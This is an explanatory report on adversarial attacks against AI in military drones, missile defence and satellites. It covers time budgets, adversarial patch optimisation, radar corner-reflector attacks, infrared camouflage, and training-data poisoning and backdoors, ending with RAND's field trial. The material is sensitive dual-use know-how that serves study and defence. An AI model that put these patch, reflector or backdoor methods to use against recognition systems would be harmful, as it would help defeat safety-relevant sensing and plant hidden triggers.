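# Adversarial attacks on AI in time-critical military and space systems

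## What makes a military or space system time-critical, and what does its AI do?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone could deliberately make a system that learns from data fail, and how its builders could prevent that. Much of the early work concerned spam filters and photo classifiers, which can tolerate delays. Military vehicles, missile defences and satellites are often time-critical, meaning that their output is useful only up to a certain moment. For example, correctly identifying a tank doesn't help a drone that has already flown past it. An attacker can therefore defeat a time-critical system by making its AI either wrong or late.

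### From observation to action

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, found several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle the most valuable of them and dropped explosives on it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). BAE Systems made the drone and the Swedish start-up Scaleout supplied the AI. The AI ran on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer module, according to Downing's *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026). People still set the limits. They drew the map the drone relied on, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), and kept a pilot on standby, who never had to step in.

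Such a drone processes each camera frame in stages. In the sensing stage, the camera and its electronics turn light into an image. A detector, usually a neural network, then draws boxes around the things in the image that look like vehicles and labels each one. A tracker links each box to the boxes in earlier frames, so that a truck that appears in thirty frames counts as one truck. The decision stage ranks the tracked objects and picks a course. In the action stage, the drone sends a command to its motors and turns.

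The table below gives a time budget for each stage, first for a drone and then for a much slower chain, intercepting a long-range missile while its engines burn. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real product.

| Stage | Drone steering towards a vehicle | Interception of a missile under power |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 20 ms | 20 s |
| Detection | 30 ms | 10 s |
| Tracking | 5 ms | 15 s |
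| Decision | 5 ms | 30 s |
| Action | 20 ms | 85 s |
| Completion | 80 ms | 160 s |
| Deadline | 100 ms | 170 s |
| Slack | 20 ms | 10 s |

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI down, cites 15.2 milliseconds for an ordinary run of a small detector, which is close to the drone's detection budget. That test used a desktop graphics card, and a drone's computer would probably take longer.

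The deadline is the last moment when an output is still useful to the system. Slack is the time left between finishing a computation and its deadline. Gu and colleagues write it as S = d − f, where d is the deadline and f is the completion time, so negative slack means a missed deadline. If the drone's detector took 55 milliseconds instead of 30, the chain would finish after 105 milliseconds and miss its 100-millisecond deadline, with a slack of −5 milliseconds, even if the detector placed every box correctly.

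The deadline comes from the physics of the mission. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in 100 milliseconds. At twice the speed, the same error in position builds up in half the time. Gu and colleagues point out that even self-driving cars have no single deadline for perception, because it changes with speed, braking distance and sensor rate.

### Milliseconds, seconds and minutes

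Flight control has the shortest deadlines. A controller that updates its commands fifty times a second has 20 milliseconds for each, well below human reaction time. AI is starting to be used in this area. According to *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026), Saab has let an AI agent control a Gripen E fighter in trials of air combat beyond visual range. An agent that chooses manoeuvres can work more slowly than the loop that moves the control surfaces, but a pilot still could not review each choice.

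Missile defences have only minutes, and sometimes seconds, to intercept a missile. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides the flight of an intercontinental missile into a boost phase of three to five minutes, when the engines burn, a midcourse phase of 20 to 30 minutes in space (for a launch from North Korea at the continental United States) and a terminal phase of less than a minute. Solid-fuel missiles burn faster, and the physicist Frederick Lamb, who chaired that study, puts their boost at about 170 seconds in Lamb (2026), *The "Golden Dome"*. He estimates that a space-based defence could not fire until 45 seconds after ignition, and would usually need another 30 seconds or more to establish that the rocket is a missile on an attack trajectory. That leaves the interceptor at most 95 seconds to reach it. A missile fired at Seattle from the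 nearest Russian base could stop boosting after 150 seconds, so an interceptor timed to arrive ten seconds before the end of a 170-second boost would be ten seconds too late.

Defenders can allow more time for a decision, but they then need more interceptors. In the American Physical Society's model of one North Korean solid-fuel missile, 30 seconds of decision time cut the reach of a fast interceptor by about 135 kilometres, or 4.5 kilometres per second of delay. Lamb calculates that a system with only 30 seconds to decide would need 4,000 interceptors in orbit to defend the continental United States against a single missile, and more if it allowed longer. This is why designers want to automate the decision, and why an attacker could benefit from delaying it by a few seconds.

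A satellite at an altitude of 500 kilometres circles the Earth in about 94 minutes and stays above any one ground station's horizon for about 11 minutes at best. Most passes are shorter because the satellite does not go directly overhead. If the onboard computer finishes a warning one minute after a pass, the warning has to wait for the next pass, at least an hour and a half later, unless another station or a relay satellite is in reach.

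### Recognition, navigation and allocation

The first of the three AI jobs that matter most in these chains is target recognition. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data. The Swedish drone is a tested example, and Russia may already have fielded another. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who took apart this wreck and others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relayed the story from The New York Times. The claim comes from one side in the war about the other's weapon, but it rests on recovered hardware.

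Navigation, taken broadly, means working out where a vehicle is, which way it points and how it should move next. Off-road vehicles from DARPA, the US military's research agency, do this on the ground. In *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026), a neural network steered an orbiting CubeSat, a satellite about the size of one or two shoeboxes. The network found the Moon in images from a heat camera, and the satellite turned to keep the Moon in the centre of the frame.

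Their early runs illustrate how delay can cause problems without an attacker. The satellite kept swinging past the Moon. The camera software queued four frames at one frame per second, so the commands were based on stale images, and a mistaken setting doubled every correction. During January 2026, the team cut the queue to one frame, doubled the frame rate and reduced the corrections, partly to compensate for the remaining delay. The mean pointing error over the first three minutes of a run fell from about 200 pixels to 7. Some of that improvement came from fixing the doubled correction, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the delay.

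Resource allocation means assigning scarce assets, such as interceptors to missiles, radio beams to users, or a camera to patches of ground. *On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026) describes a satellite's task by the time window in which it can be done, the resources it uses and the value it yields. The allocator looks for the set of tasks with the highest total value that fits the time windows and the available resources.

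A July 2025 test by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is a small example, with one sensor to allocate. According to NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter*, the satellite looked ahead along its path, ran an AI model on the images and chose where to point its instrument, all in less than 90 seconds and without human involvement. It tilted forward to scan 500 kilometres ahead, according to The Next Web's *A satellite just used AI to make its own decisions in space* (2025). isstracker.pl's *Using AI to scan the Earth* gives its ground speed as 7.5 kilometres per second, so it would pass over the scanned spot after about 67 seconds, and a later answer would concern ground already behind it.

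AI that moves a satellite's radio beams between users is less mature. In *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, Shigol, Peled and colleagues (2026) found promising simulations of it but no deployment in orbit. They judged most uses of machine learning in satellites to be at the stage of simulations and test beds.

### Computing in orbit

Satellites have little electrical power and no air to carry heat away, and flight-proven processors are slow. The main computer of the Perseverance Mars rover, launched in 2020, runs at 200 megahertz with 256 megabytes of memory. Lupu and colleagues flew a much faster commercial Nvidia module but kept their payload off except during experiments. The payload's storage drive logged about 45 hours of operation in a year, or about 0.5% of the time. Defences that run a second model alongside the first, or run the same model many times,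 use more of this limited power, cooling and processing capacity.

Wang lists three errors that radiation can cause when a charged particle hits a computer: a flipped bit in memory, a crashed processor and, worst for the user, a number corrupted without any error message. When engineers at The Aerospace Corporation tested storage drives in a proton beam, the model they later flew did best. For an orbit at 500 kilometres, they still expected a fault that only a power cycle would clear about once every two years, and a roughly 10 per cent chance that the drive would fail permanently within two years. In flight, two complete checks of the stored files found no corruption. That is reassuring for a mild orbit and a payload that is mostly off, but it is weaker evidence for a military satellite that runs continuously. Radiation can also help hide an attack, because an operator who sees a strange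 output must first rule out a particle strike.

Nobody can replace a part on a satellite in orbit, so operators repair it by sending new software during a contact window. Lupu and colleagues flew a patched version on 9 January after a run on 6 January went badly. They also stored a copy of the file system as it was at launch, so that the satellite could revert to it. Such a copy protects against later corruption, but reverting to it would also restore anything an attacker had planted before launch.

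### How a small change fools a neural network

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer, often one the attacker chose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US standards institute NIST, traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute such inputs for neural networks. One group posed the task as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest change δ to an image x that makes the model assign x + δ to the class the attacker wants.

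The change δ can be tiny because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a toy model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs "tank" if the sum is above zero. The image has 100,000 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A change of 0.01 in each pixel's brightness is hard to see. If the changes are randomly up or down, most cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 0.03. If an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, every change raises the sum, which moves by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10, about 300 times as far.

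Close to any given image, a deep network often behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and calculus gives the slope for every pixel. Vassilev and colleagues also mention an explanation compatible with this arithmetic, that models rely on features that do not match human perception. An attacker who disturbs those features may leave the picture looking normal to a person.

An attacker in the field can rarely control individual pixels. A more practical method is an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern optimised to make a vision model err. A patch is less subtle because it changes a small area as strongly as the attacker likes, and it has to keep working as distance, angle and light change.

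### Wrong or late, and by which route

An integrity attack makes the AI's output wrong, while a latency attack forces extra computation, which can delay the output or use more resources. For instance, an attacker can fill an image with spurious objects that the software must sort through. The answer may stay the same, often because the attacker designed it that way, and Gu and colleagues warn that a monitor that checks only accuracy can miss such an attack completely. The NIST guide classifies latency attacks as attacks on availability, the ability to obtain timely and reliable service.

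Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its internal weights. A black-box attack works without access to the model's internals, and a grey-box attack uses partial knowledge. Researchers study white-box attacks because they show the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and report that recent methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can send that many queries to an online service, but not to an enemy missile.

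An attacker can build a substitute model, design the attack on that and hope it also works on the real one, or it can capture a system that contains the real model. The Ukrainian investigators had several drone wrecks to work from. When a weapon crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy may recover its computer and, unless encryption or damage prevents it, its model too, so designers of expendable drones would be unwise to rely on secrecy.

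An attacker can reach the AI by four routes: the scene, the signal, the training data and the software. The first two work during the mission. The attacker can change the scene the sensor observes, as researchers did when they put black and white stickers on road signs, or send false radar echoes, false satellite-navigation signals or forged messages between vehicles. The other two routes are available earlier. Poisoning means corrupting training data or updates so that the trained model misbehaves, and it can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Someone with access to the code, a third-party library or the stored weights can also alter them directly. Attacks through the training data or software can persist from one mission to the next, and a satellite can carry them into orbit.

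### Jamming and decoys

Plain jamming drowns a signal in noise. The receiver loses information whether or not it feeds an AI, and operators usually notice that something is wrong. An attack on the model leaves the sensor and the link working and exploits how the software processes good data. Shigol and colleagues therefore list jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) as attacks on communications, separate from attacks on the model, though a false signal can also carry an adversarial input. Latency attacks differ from network flooding in a similar way. Flooding requires a large volume of traffic, whereas Gu and colleagues describe single inputs of ordinary size that trigger far more computation than they should.

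Decoys such as inflatable tanks and dummy warheads predate adversarial attacks on AI. They imitate the real object, and a good one fools people as well as machines. An adversarial pattern can fool a machine without looking like any real object. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks gave the example of an image classifier that labelled a turtle as a rifle, a mistake no human intelligence officer would make. He argued that such inputs can matter in practice even though they take effort to construct, because a military opponent has the time and the motive, and often controls the ground where the machine will operate.

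Danks proposed keeping people in the loop, since the tricks that fool a model seldom fool a person, but he conceded that people may have no time to look at the evidence. They certainly have none when a flight controller must act within 20 milliseconds, and in a boost-phase defence each second a person spends looking reduces the defence's reach by several kilometres. The machine itself has to do the checking within the slack, perhaps with a simpler fallback controller that takes over from the AI.

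## How can a target-recognition model be made to miss or misname a target?

A detector gives each candidate box in an image an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, and a score for each class the object might belong to. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold and labels the rest. An attacker can push a real vehicle's score below the threshold so that the detector misses it, or raise the score of a patch of empty ground so that the detector reports a false target. The attacker can also leave the box in place and change its label.

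A user may never learn that the model missed a target, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it, and a strike drone flies on. A false target is easier to notice, but by then the system may have used several seconds of a sensor's time or a munition, which hits whatever is really there. If the model mislabels a vehicle, the vehicle stays visible and a person with time to look could still correct the mistake, but an unsupervised drone would act on it. The Swedish drone ranked the objects it found by value, so confusing tanks with lorries would have moved tanks down its list and lorries up.

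### What the optimisation minimises

To make an adversarial patch, the attacker starts with an arbitrary pattern, pastes it into pictures of the target and runs the detector on them. Software then changes each pixel of the patch slightly in the direction that lowers the detector's score, and repeats this, often thousands of times.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, minimised a sum of three terms:

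loss = highest objectness score in the image + penalty for unprintable colours + penalty for abrupt colour changes

The first term uses the highest score because a detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one vehicle, and one remaining box is enough to detect it. The colour penalty accounts for printers being unable to reproduce every colour a screen can show. The last term favours smooth patterns over pixel-sized noise, which a printer and a distant camera would blur. Smoothness also helped in one digital test, before any printing. Patches made without the smoothness penalty cut objectness by 33%, compared with about 80% for a moderate penalty. A very strong penalty flattened the pattern to nearly one colour, and the cut fell to 47%.

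A pattern tuned to a single photograph relies on every pixel landing in exactly the right place. If the drone climbs ten metres or a cloud passes, the patch appears in the image at another size and brightness, and its pixels no longer line up with the weights they were meant to exploit. The attacker therefore minimises the average loss over many simulated views:

δ* = argmin over δ of E[ loss(image with patch δ, seen from viewpoint θ under conditions C) ]

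δ is the pattern, θ covers distance and angle, C covers printing and light, and E is the average over all these conditions. Researchers call the method expectation over transformation. It produces a pattern that is weaker in any one view than a pattern designed for that view, but that keeps some effect in most views.

An adversarial patch loses much of its strength when it has to work across many images instead of one. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested patches against a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image as vehicle, road and so on, in 24 simulated overhead views. Patterns optimised separately for each view erased 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch, while a single pattern optimised over 855 training images erased only 6.5%. Realistic limits on printing reduced these figures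 to 26% and 3%. A patch that has to work on every vehicle from every height therefore does most of its damage to the pixels it covers, much as a tarpaulin would. Pictures of a whole vehicle vanishing from a model's output often come from patterns fitted to one picture.

Distance also limits the detail an attacker can use in a patch. At a height where each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre patch is only about 36 pixels wide, and the camera averages away any detail smaller than a pixel.

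### Patches seen from above

Woo and Lee tested their patches on YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018. They had full access to the model, which they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. The roof patch measured about 1.19 by 0.84 metres when printed. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of objects it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Pasting the patch digitally onto the car roofs cut mAP from 56.2% to 6.0%.

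A random pattern in the same place cut mAP to 20.0%, so about 36 of the 50 percentage points lost came from simply covering the roof. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimised pattern. Their objectness scores support this, falling 73% with the optimised patch and 29% with the random one, but the mAP figures for the roof patch do not. The choice of measure also affects their finding that averaging over simulated fog, rain and snow does not help. Patches optimised that way reduced objectness less but reduced mAP further, to 4.1% for the roof patch, and a user who wants to know whether the detector still finds cars should care more about mAP. In results that Woo and Lee credit to Du and colleagues (2022), printed patches reduced the detector's confidence to between a fifth and three quarters of its usual level.

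Shrestha and colleagues made a stricter comparison, testing their optimised decal against an ordinary one of the same size. They put the two-metre decal on vehicles in a simulated city, using only colours that their printer had reproduced on a test chart. The test covered 2,534 images, taken from heights of 19 to 63 metres, of three vehicles that had not been used in the optimisation. With the optimised decal, the four detectors missed between 3% and 5% of the vehicles they had found before, but they also missed between 1% and 5% with the ordinary decal. The optimised pattern never added more than 1.8 percentage points to the ordinary decal's effect, even against a detector whose weights the attackers had used.

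The segmentation models varied far more. One failed on 77% of the vehicles it had previously located, against 17% with the ordinary decal, while another failed on fewer than 2%. For a third model, which the researchers studied most closely, success depended heavily on where the camera was:

| Camera position | Share of vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Nearly overhead, 19–30 m up | 69% |
| Nearly overhead, 30–40 m up | 18% |
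| Nearly overhead, 40–50 m up | 7% |
| Nearly overhead, 50–63 m up | 4% |
| More than 60° from overhead, all heights | 0% |

Lighting had less effect, with the decal's success rate ranging from 11% to 17% at different times of day. Across all views, the decal succeeded against this model 12.7% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a plain grey square.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal to scale, put it on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to the simulated heights. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. With no successes in 21 trials, the decal's true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% (1 − 0.05^(1/21), at 95% confidence), so the test is too small to show that printing ruins the attack. Limiting the decal to printable colours did not always weaken it. Against three of six segmentation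 models, the printable version was stronger, and the researchers could not establish why, even after testing eleven more palettes.

The two studies differ in their detectors, images and measures, so no single cause explains the gap between their results. Woo and Lee show how badly one older detector can fail when the attacker has its weights. The results from Shrestha and colleagues are a better guide to attacks on a detector the attacker has never seen, and they suggest that a roof decal would add very little.

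A bright patch can also reveal the vehicle it is meant to hide. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten pasted ten published patches into satellite images and trained a second detector to find them. It achieved an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. The detector had trained on the same ten patterns, so the test does not show that it would recognise a new one. Even so, a crew that covers its vehicle with a known pattern may hide it from one model but make it easier to find with another trained to detect such patches.

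This is one reason some researchers have moved from patches to camouflage that people would also overlook. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes an image generator that repaints a whole vehicle to blend with its surroundings and deceive detectors. *VFACamou* (2026) applies a similar idea to clothing that hides soldiers from drone cameras, and reports lower detection rates across eight detectors. A pattern that covers every side can keep working at low angles, where a roof decal is barely visible. But the attacker has to repaint the vehicle instead of sticking on a decal, and the pattern has to work from many more directions.

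### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) transmits microwave pulses and maps how strongly each spot on the ground returns them, without recording colour. At 9.6 gigahertz, a common frequency for this work, the wavelength is about three centimetres. A thin layer of ordinary ink hardly affects the echo at that wavelength, so an attacker has to change the radar reflections.

The usual tool is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles to one another. A radar pulse that enters the corner bounces between the plates and returns the way it came, so even a small reflector makes a bright spot in the image. The reflector works only for a radar within about 45 degrees of the direction it faces. Earlier simulated attacks relied on the assumption that the attacker knew where the radar would be and could point the reflectors at it, which Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) dropped in *SAIPAS*.

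The software searches for one arrangement of reflectors that maximises the classifier's average error over many viewing angles, the same averaging that patch designers use. To score an arrangement, it calculates each reflector's echo from each angle, turns the echoes into an image with the processing a real radar would use, and adds that image to a real radar image of the vehicle. The classifier then labels the combined image. A genetic algorithm keeps the best arrangements and recombines them to generate the next ones to test.

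The genuine pictures came from MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s that shows ten types of vehicle from all sides. The fooling rate is the share of correctly labelled pictures that the classifier gets wrong once the reflectors are present. All the results in the table are from white-box tests of one classifier.

| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the radar's angle | Fooling rate |
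|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| 3, optimised | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4, optimised | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 8, optimised | Nothing | 82.2% |
| 1, optimised | Within 45° | 47.3% |
| 1, optimised | Exactly | Up to 99.2% |

The low figure for random placement rules out the explanation that any few bright spots would confuse the classifier. The highest figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers measured it on the same pictures they had used to optimise the reflector. An attacker who doesn't know the angle is still at a disadvantage, but can partly make up for it with more hardware. Attacks sometimes worked at least as well without knowledge of the model. Arrangements designed for one classifier fooled another, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, though most other combinations did worse than a direct attack.

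According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has tested such an attack end to end against a flying radar. Their simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the hull and the reflectors, and it treats reflectors as visible to the radar even where the vehicle would hide them. The attacker also needs good estimates of the radar's specifications, must position each reflector precisely, and must then keep the vehicle still. Each MSTAR picture already has a vehicle in the middle, so the experiment measures wrong labels but not missed targets. Reflectors add bright spots, and in a system that first searches a wide scene, they might make the vehicle easier to find while making it harder to name.

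A purely digital attack ignores all of these physical problems. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) slightly stretched finished radar images, with tighter limits on the vehicle than on the ground around it. In white-box tests on eight classifiers, the warped images caused errors 78.6% of the time on average, against 73.0% for a standard attack that changes pixel values. An attacker would need access to the image after the radar had formed it and before it reached the classifier, and someone with that access could probably just replace the image or the classifier's answer. Zhang and colleagues accept that physical versions remain difficult and suggest false radar signals as a possible route. Their success rate is higher than the one for four reflectors, but each image had its own warp, whereas a single arrangement of reflectors has to work from every side.

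The warping experiment is more useful for showing what the classifiers relied on. Zhang and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most influenced the answer, and found that the ground often mattered more than the vehicle. MSTAR may have encouraged this, because all its pictures of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene, so a network can score well by learning the background. Milligan, in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, notes that classifiers often exceed 95% accuracy on these images, and questions how representative the dataset is. Fooling rates measured on MSTAR may be unrepresentative for the same reason. A recogniser trained on many kinds of terrain might resist an attack that exploits the background, or it might have other weaknesses that tests on MSTAR cannot detect.

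### Infrared

A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so an attacker has to change how warm the target's surface looks. The best-known designs are clothes. *HotCold Block* is designed to fool thermal detectors, and *Infrared Invisible Clothing* aims to hide its wearer from several angles. A vehicle is harder to disguise than a person because its engine and exhaust are hot, and there is much less published evidence on hiding vehicles from thermal cameras than from ordinary ones.

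Designers often pair a thermal camera with an ordinary one, hoping that a trick that fools one will fail against the other. One project produced a single patch meant to work in both kinds of image, and the later *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacks the combination itself by exploiting misalignment between the object's visible and infrared images. A second sensor makes an attack harder, but matching the two images adds a step that can go wrong.

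### Poisoning and backdoors

Patches and reflectors have to fool a model that is already trained, but an attacker with access to the training process can teach the model to make mistakes. In the simplest version, the attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some training images and changes their labels. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) illustrates this with pictures of military jets that carry a small magenta square and the label "airliner". The trained model still recognises ordinary jets but classifies a jet with the square as an airliner. The trigger doesn't need to exploit an existing weakness in the model, so it can be much simpler than an adversarial patch.

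The attacker could be a contributor to a public image collection, a labelling contractor, a programmer or the supplier of a ready-made model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against backdoors, reports that some attackers leave the labels correct and alter only the images. This suits someone who supplies images but doesn't control the labels. Altering only the images is harder, because the change has to affect what the model learns without a reviewer noticing it.

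Tests of accuracy usually miss a backdoor, and the attacker's own objective explains why. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, write it as a sum to be minimised:

error on clean images + λ × error on triggered images

The first term trains the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. The second trains it to give the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present, and λ sets the second term's weight. A test set of clean images measures only the first term, and the developer cannot test the second without knowing what the trigger looks like.

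On simple images, a backdoor can work almost every time its trigger appears and have little effect on accuracy otherwise. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that backdoors in models that sort handwritten digits and pictures of clothes worked on 96.7% to 100% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean digits changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and accuracy on clean pictures of clothes fell by at most 3.3 points.

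Military images proved harder to poison. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, collected and labelled a small set of pictures of military and civilian vehicles and tried to plant a backdoor in a detector trained on it. They used a visible patch as the trigger because they reasoned that an enemy would struggle to insert digital noise into a well-protected military camera but could attach a printed patch to a tank. The backdoor worked only after they had poisoned a substantial share of the training data, which made them doubt how practical the attack is.

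That doubt applies most to an outsider who slips a few pictures into a huge public collection, and less to a supplier who controls a whole dataset or provides a finished model. Liezenga and colleagues point out that military developers increasingly rely on suppliers' datasets and models, because building a recogniser without them takes a very long time and is sometimes impossible. They also assume that nobody will check a large public dataset by hand, so even a conspicuous patch could get through. Their own dataset was small, and it is not known what share of a larger one an attacker would have to poison.

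An attacker can do more with a backdoor in a detector than with one in a classifier. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), an attack called BadDet, which the TNO team adapted, can make objects disappear, insert nonexistent objects or change labels. A tank crew would want its tank to disappear, while a defender might scatter cheap triggers over empty fields to create false targets. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also lists an attack with a thermal trigger, which manipulates detections by changing temperature. Any physical trigger must still be large enough for the camera to pick up, so distance limits backdoors as well as adversarial patches.

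A model trained on poisoned radar images can score well in testing if the test images are poisoned too. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes models trained on MSTAR images with cues planted in the background to match the type of vehicle, in one case a single pixel. One model scored 99.3% on test images that contained the cue but 92.7% on the original ones. Another scored 99.9% and 82.2%. A clean test set could have revealed the lower accuracy, but developers commonly split one collection at random into training and test images. If the whole collection is poisoned, the test images contain the same cue, and the developer sees only the higher score. A test set from an independent source would avoid this problem, though it would not expose a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact.

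Allies who want to share a recogniser without sharing secret radar images could use federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and sends only its model changes to a central server, which combines them without seeing the images. Hou and colleagues describe how one compromised site could plant a backdoor in every site's model. Radar images also suit the attacker because they contain speckle, a graininess that grows with the strength of the echo, which the pattern that triggers the backdoor can imitate. Many existing defences look for a site whose changes differ from the others, but speckle makes honest sites differ too, so these defences often flag the wrong sites.

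## Do attacks on target recognition work outside the laboratory?

Most of the patches and reflectors described so far existed only in software or on model cars. A real attacker has to take the pattern into the field, guess which AI model the enemy uses and hope that the camera captures the pattern from a useful angle. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, examined these obstacles in 2022 and doubted that many attackers could overcome them.

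### RAND's feasibility study

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which US forces search for one valuable enemy asset. Analysts can look at only a small share of the camera images, radar images and intercepted speech, so AI sifts the material and people check whatever it flags. The enemy wants the AI to overlook the asset. The researchers assumed that the enemy would have to alter the scene or its own transmissions, since an intruder who could alter images inside the US network could do more serious damage there.

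The first test was digital and examined how much an attacker needs to know. It used a small neural network that sorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 32-by-32-pixel images of ten kinds of everyday object, such as dogs, ships and lorries. The network labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Attackers without access to the network altered every pixel of a picture to fool a substitute, then tried the altered picture on the real network.

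| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be about 10% accurate, so even the black-box attack left the network almost useless. Complete secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. The RAND team suspected that CIFAR-10 was so uniform that the attacker's substitute network closely resembled the original. When the attacker trained on heavily blurred pictures, as if they came from a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. An army that has to guess what pictures its enemy used would probably build a much worse substitute, so the test can't be used to estimate how often an attack on a fielded recogniser would succeed.

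The team also tried two ways to make stolen knowledge less useful. It split the training data three ways to produce spare models, so that the defender could replace a stolen one. Each spare was weaker, and under the same black-box attack its accuracy was 10% to 12% instead of 18%. Shuffling the pixels in a secret order made the attacks much less effective but reduced the network's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

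### A Jeep and a drone

For the field trial, the RAND team drove a Jeep around a remote site with dense foliage and open desert while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They put printed patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. Three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead pictures, analysed the video. The attackers had full knowledge of all three detectors.

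In a preliminary digital test, the patches cut detection rates to almost zero. In the field, they interfered with the detectors only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because from higher up the camera could not resolve their patterns. At 100 feet, for example, the detectors marked one Jeep as two separate objects. Without patches, all three detectors located the Jeep in most frames, although one often labelled it a building. None of them had a "Jeep" class, and two had not been trained on desert scenes. The report describes the effect of the printed patches in words and sample frames but gives no detection rate, so the results are hard to compare with later trials.

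Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft observe targets. With the drone's camera, a patch that works at 100 feet would need to be 250 times as wide at 25,000 feet. But surveillance aircraft carry longer lenses, which enlarge the patch as well as the vehicle, so the estimate is probably too high for them. The trial suggests that a detector can still find a vehicle when the patch on it is too blurred to work, which favours the defender at any distance.

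The height limit is less reassuring for a small strike drone, which has to come close to its target. As the drone descends, the patch grows in the image and becomes easier to resolve, and the drone has less time to recover from an error. But by then its tracker may already be following the vehicle, which could make the patch irrelevant. RAND imagined a surveillance mission with human review, and the trial did not test a final approach.

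The study also argues that video protects the defender. Even if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames, a camera running at 30 frames per second would still produce a correct detection every 3.3 seconds on average (100 ÷ 30), and good software could build a track from those detections. But a drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 50 metres in that time. The calculation also assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, when successive frames are nearly identical and a detector fooled by one will often be fooled by the next. If the camera got only one independent look per second, the average wait would be 100 seconds, which would be too long for an attack drone, though not for an analyst following a parked vehicle.

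### Radar, speech and the case for simpler methods

For radar, the RAND team used composite images that placed vehicles from the MSTAR dataset in larger scenes, so a detector had to find and identify each vehicle. Simulated corner reflectors on the vehicles reduced the detector's mean average precision (mAP) from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random over the scene had no measurable effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored its mAP to 56%.

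The researchers concluded that AI added no new practical weakness to this kind of radar. Reflectors are cheap and portable, but they make bright spots that even simple software can find and that would prompt a closer look. An enemy with a transmitter that can insert false echoes could fool people as well as AI, so they would have little reason to use a pattern that fools only AI. The retraining result is weaker support for the conclusion, because the reflector was always in the same position on the vehicle and the detector could learn to expect it there. The optimised arrangements in SAIPAS also haven't been tested against an airborne radar.

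The speech test compared an optimised attack directly with cruder methods. A program that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time on average:

| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimised adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

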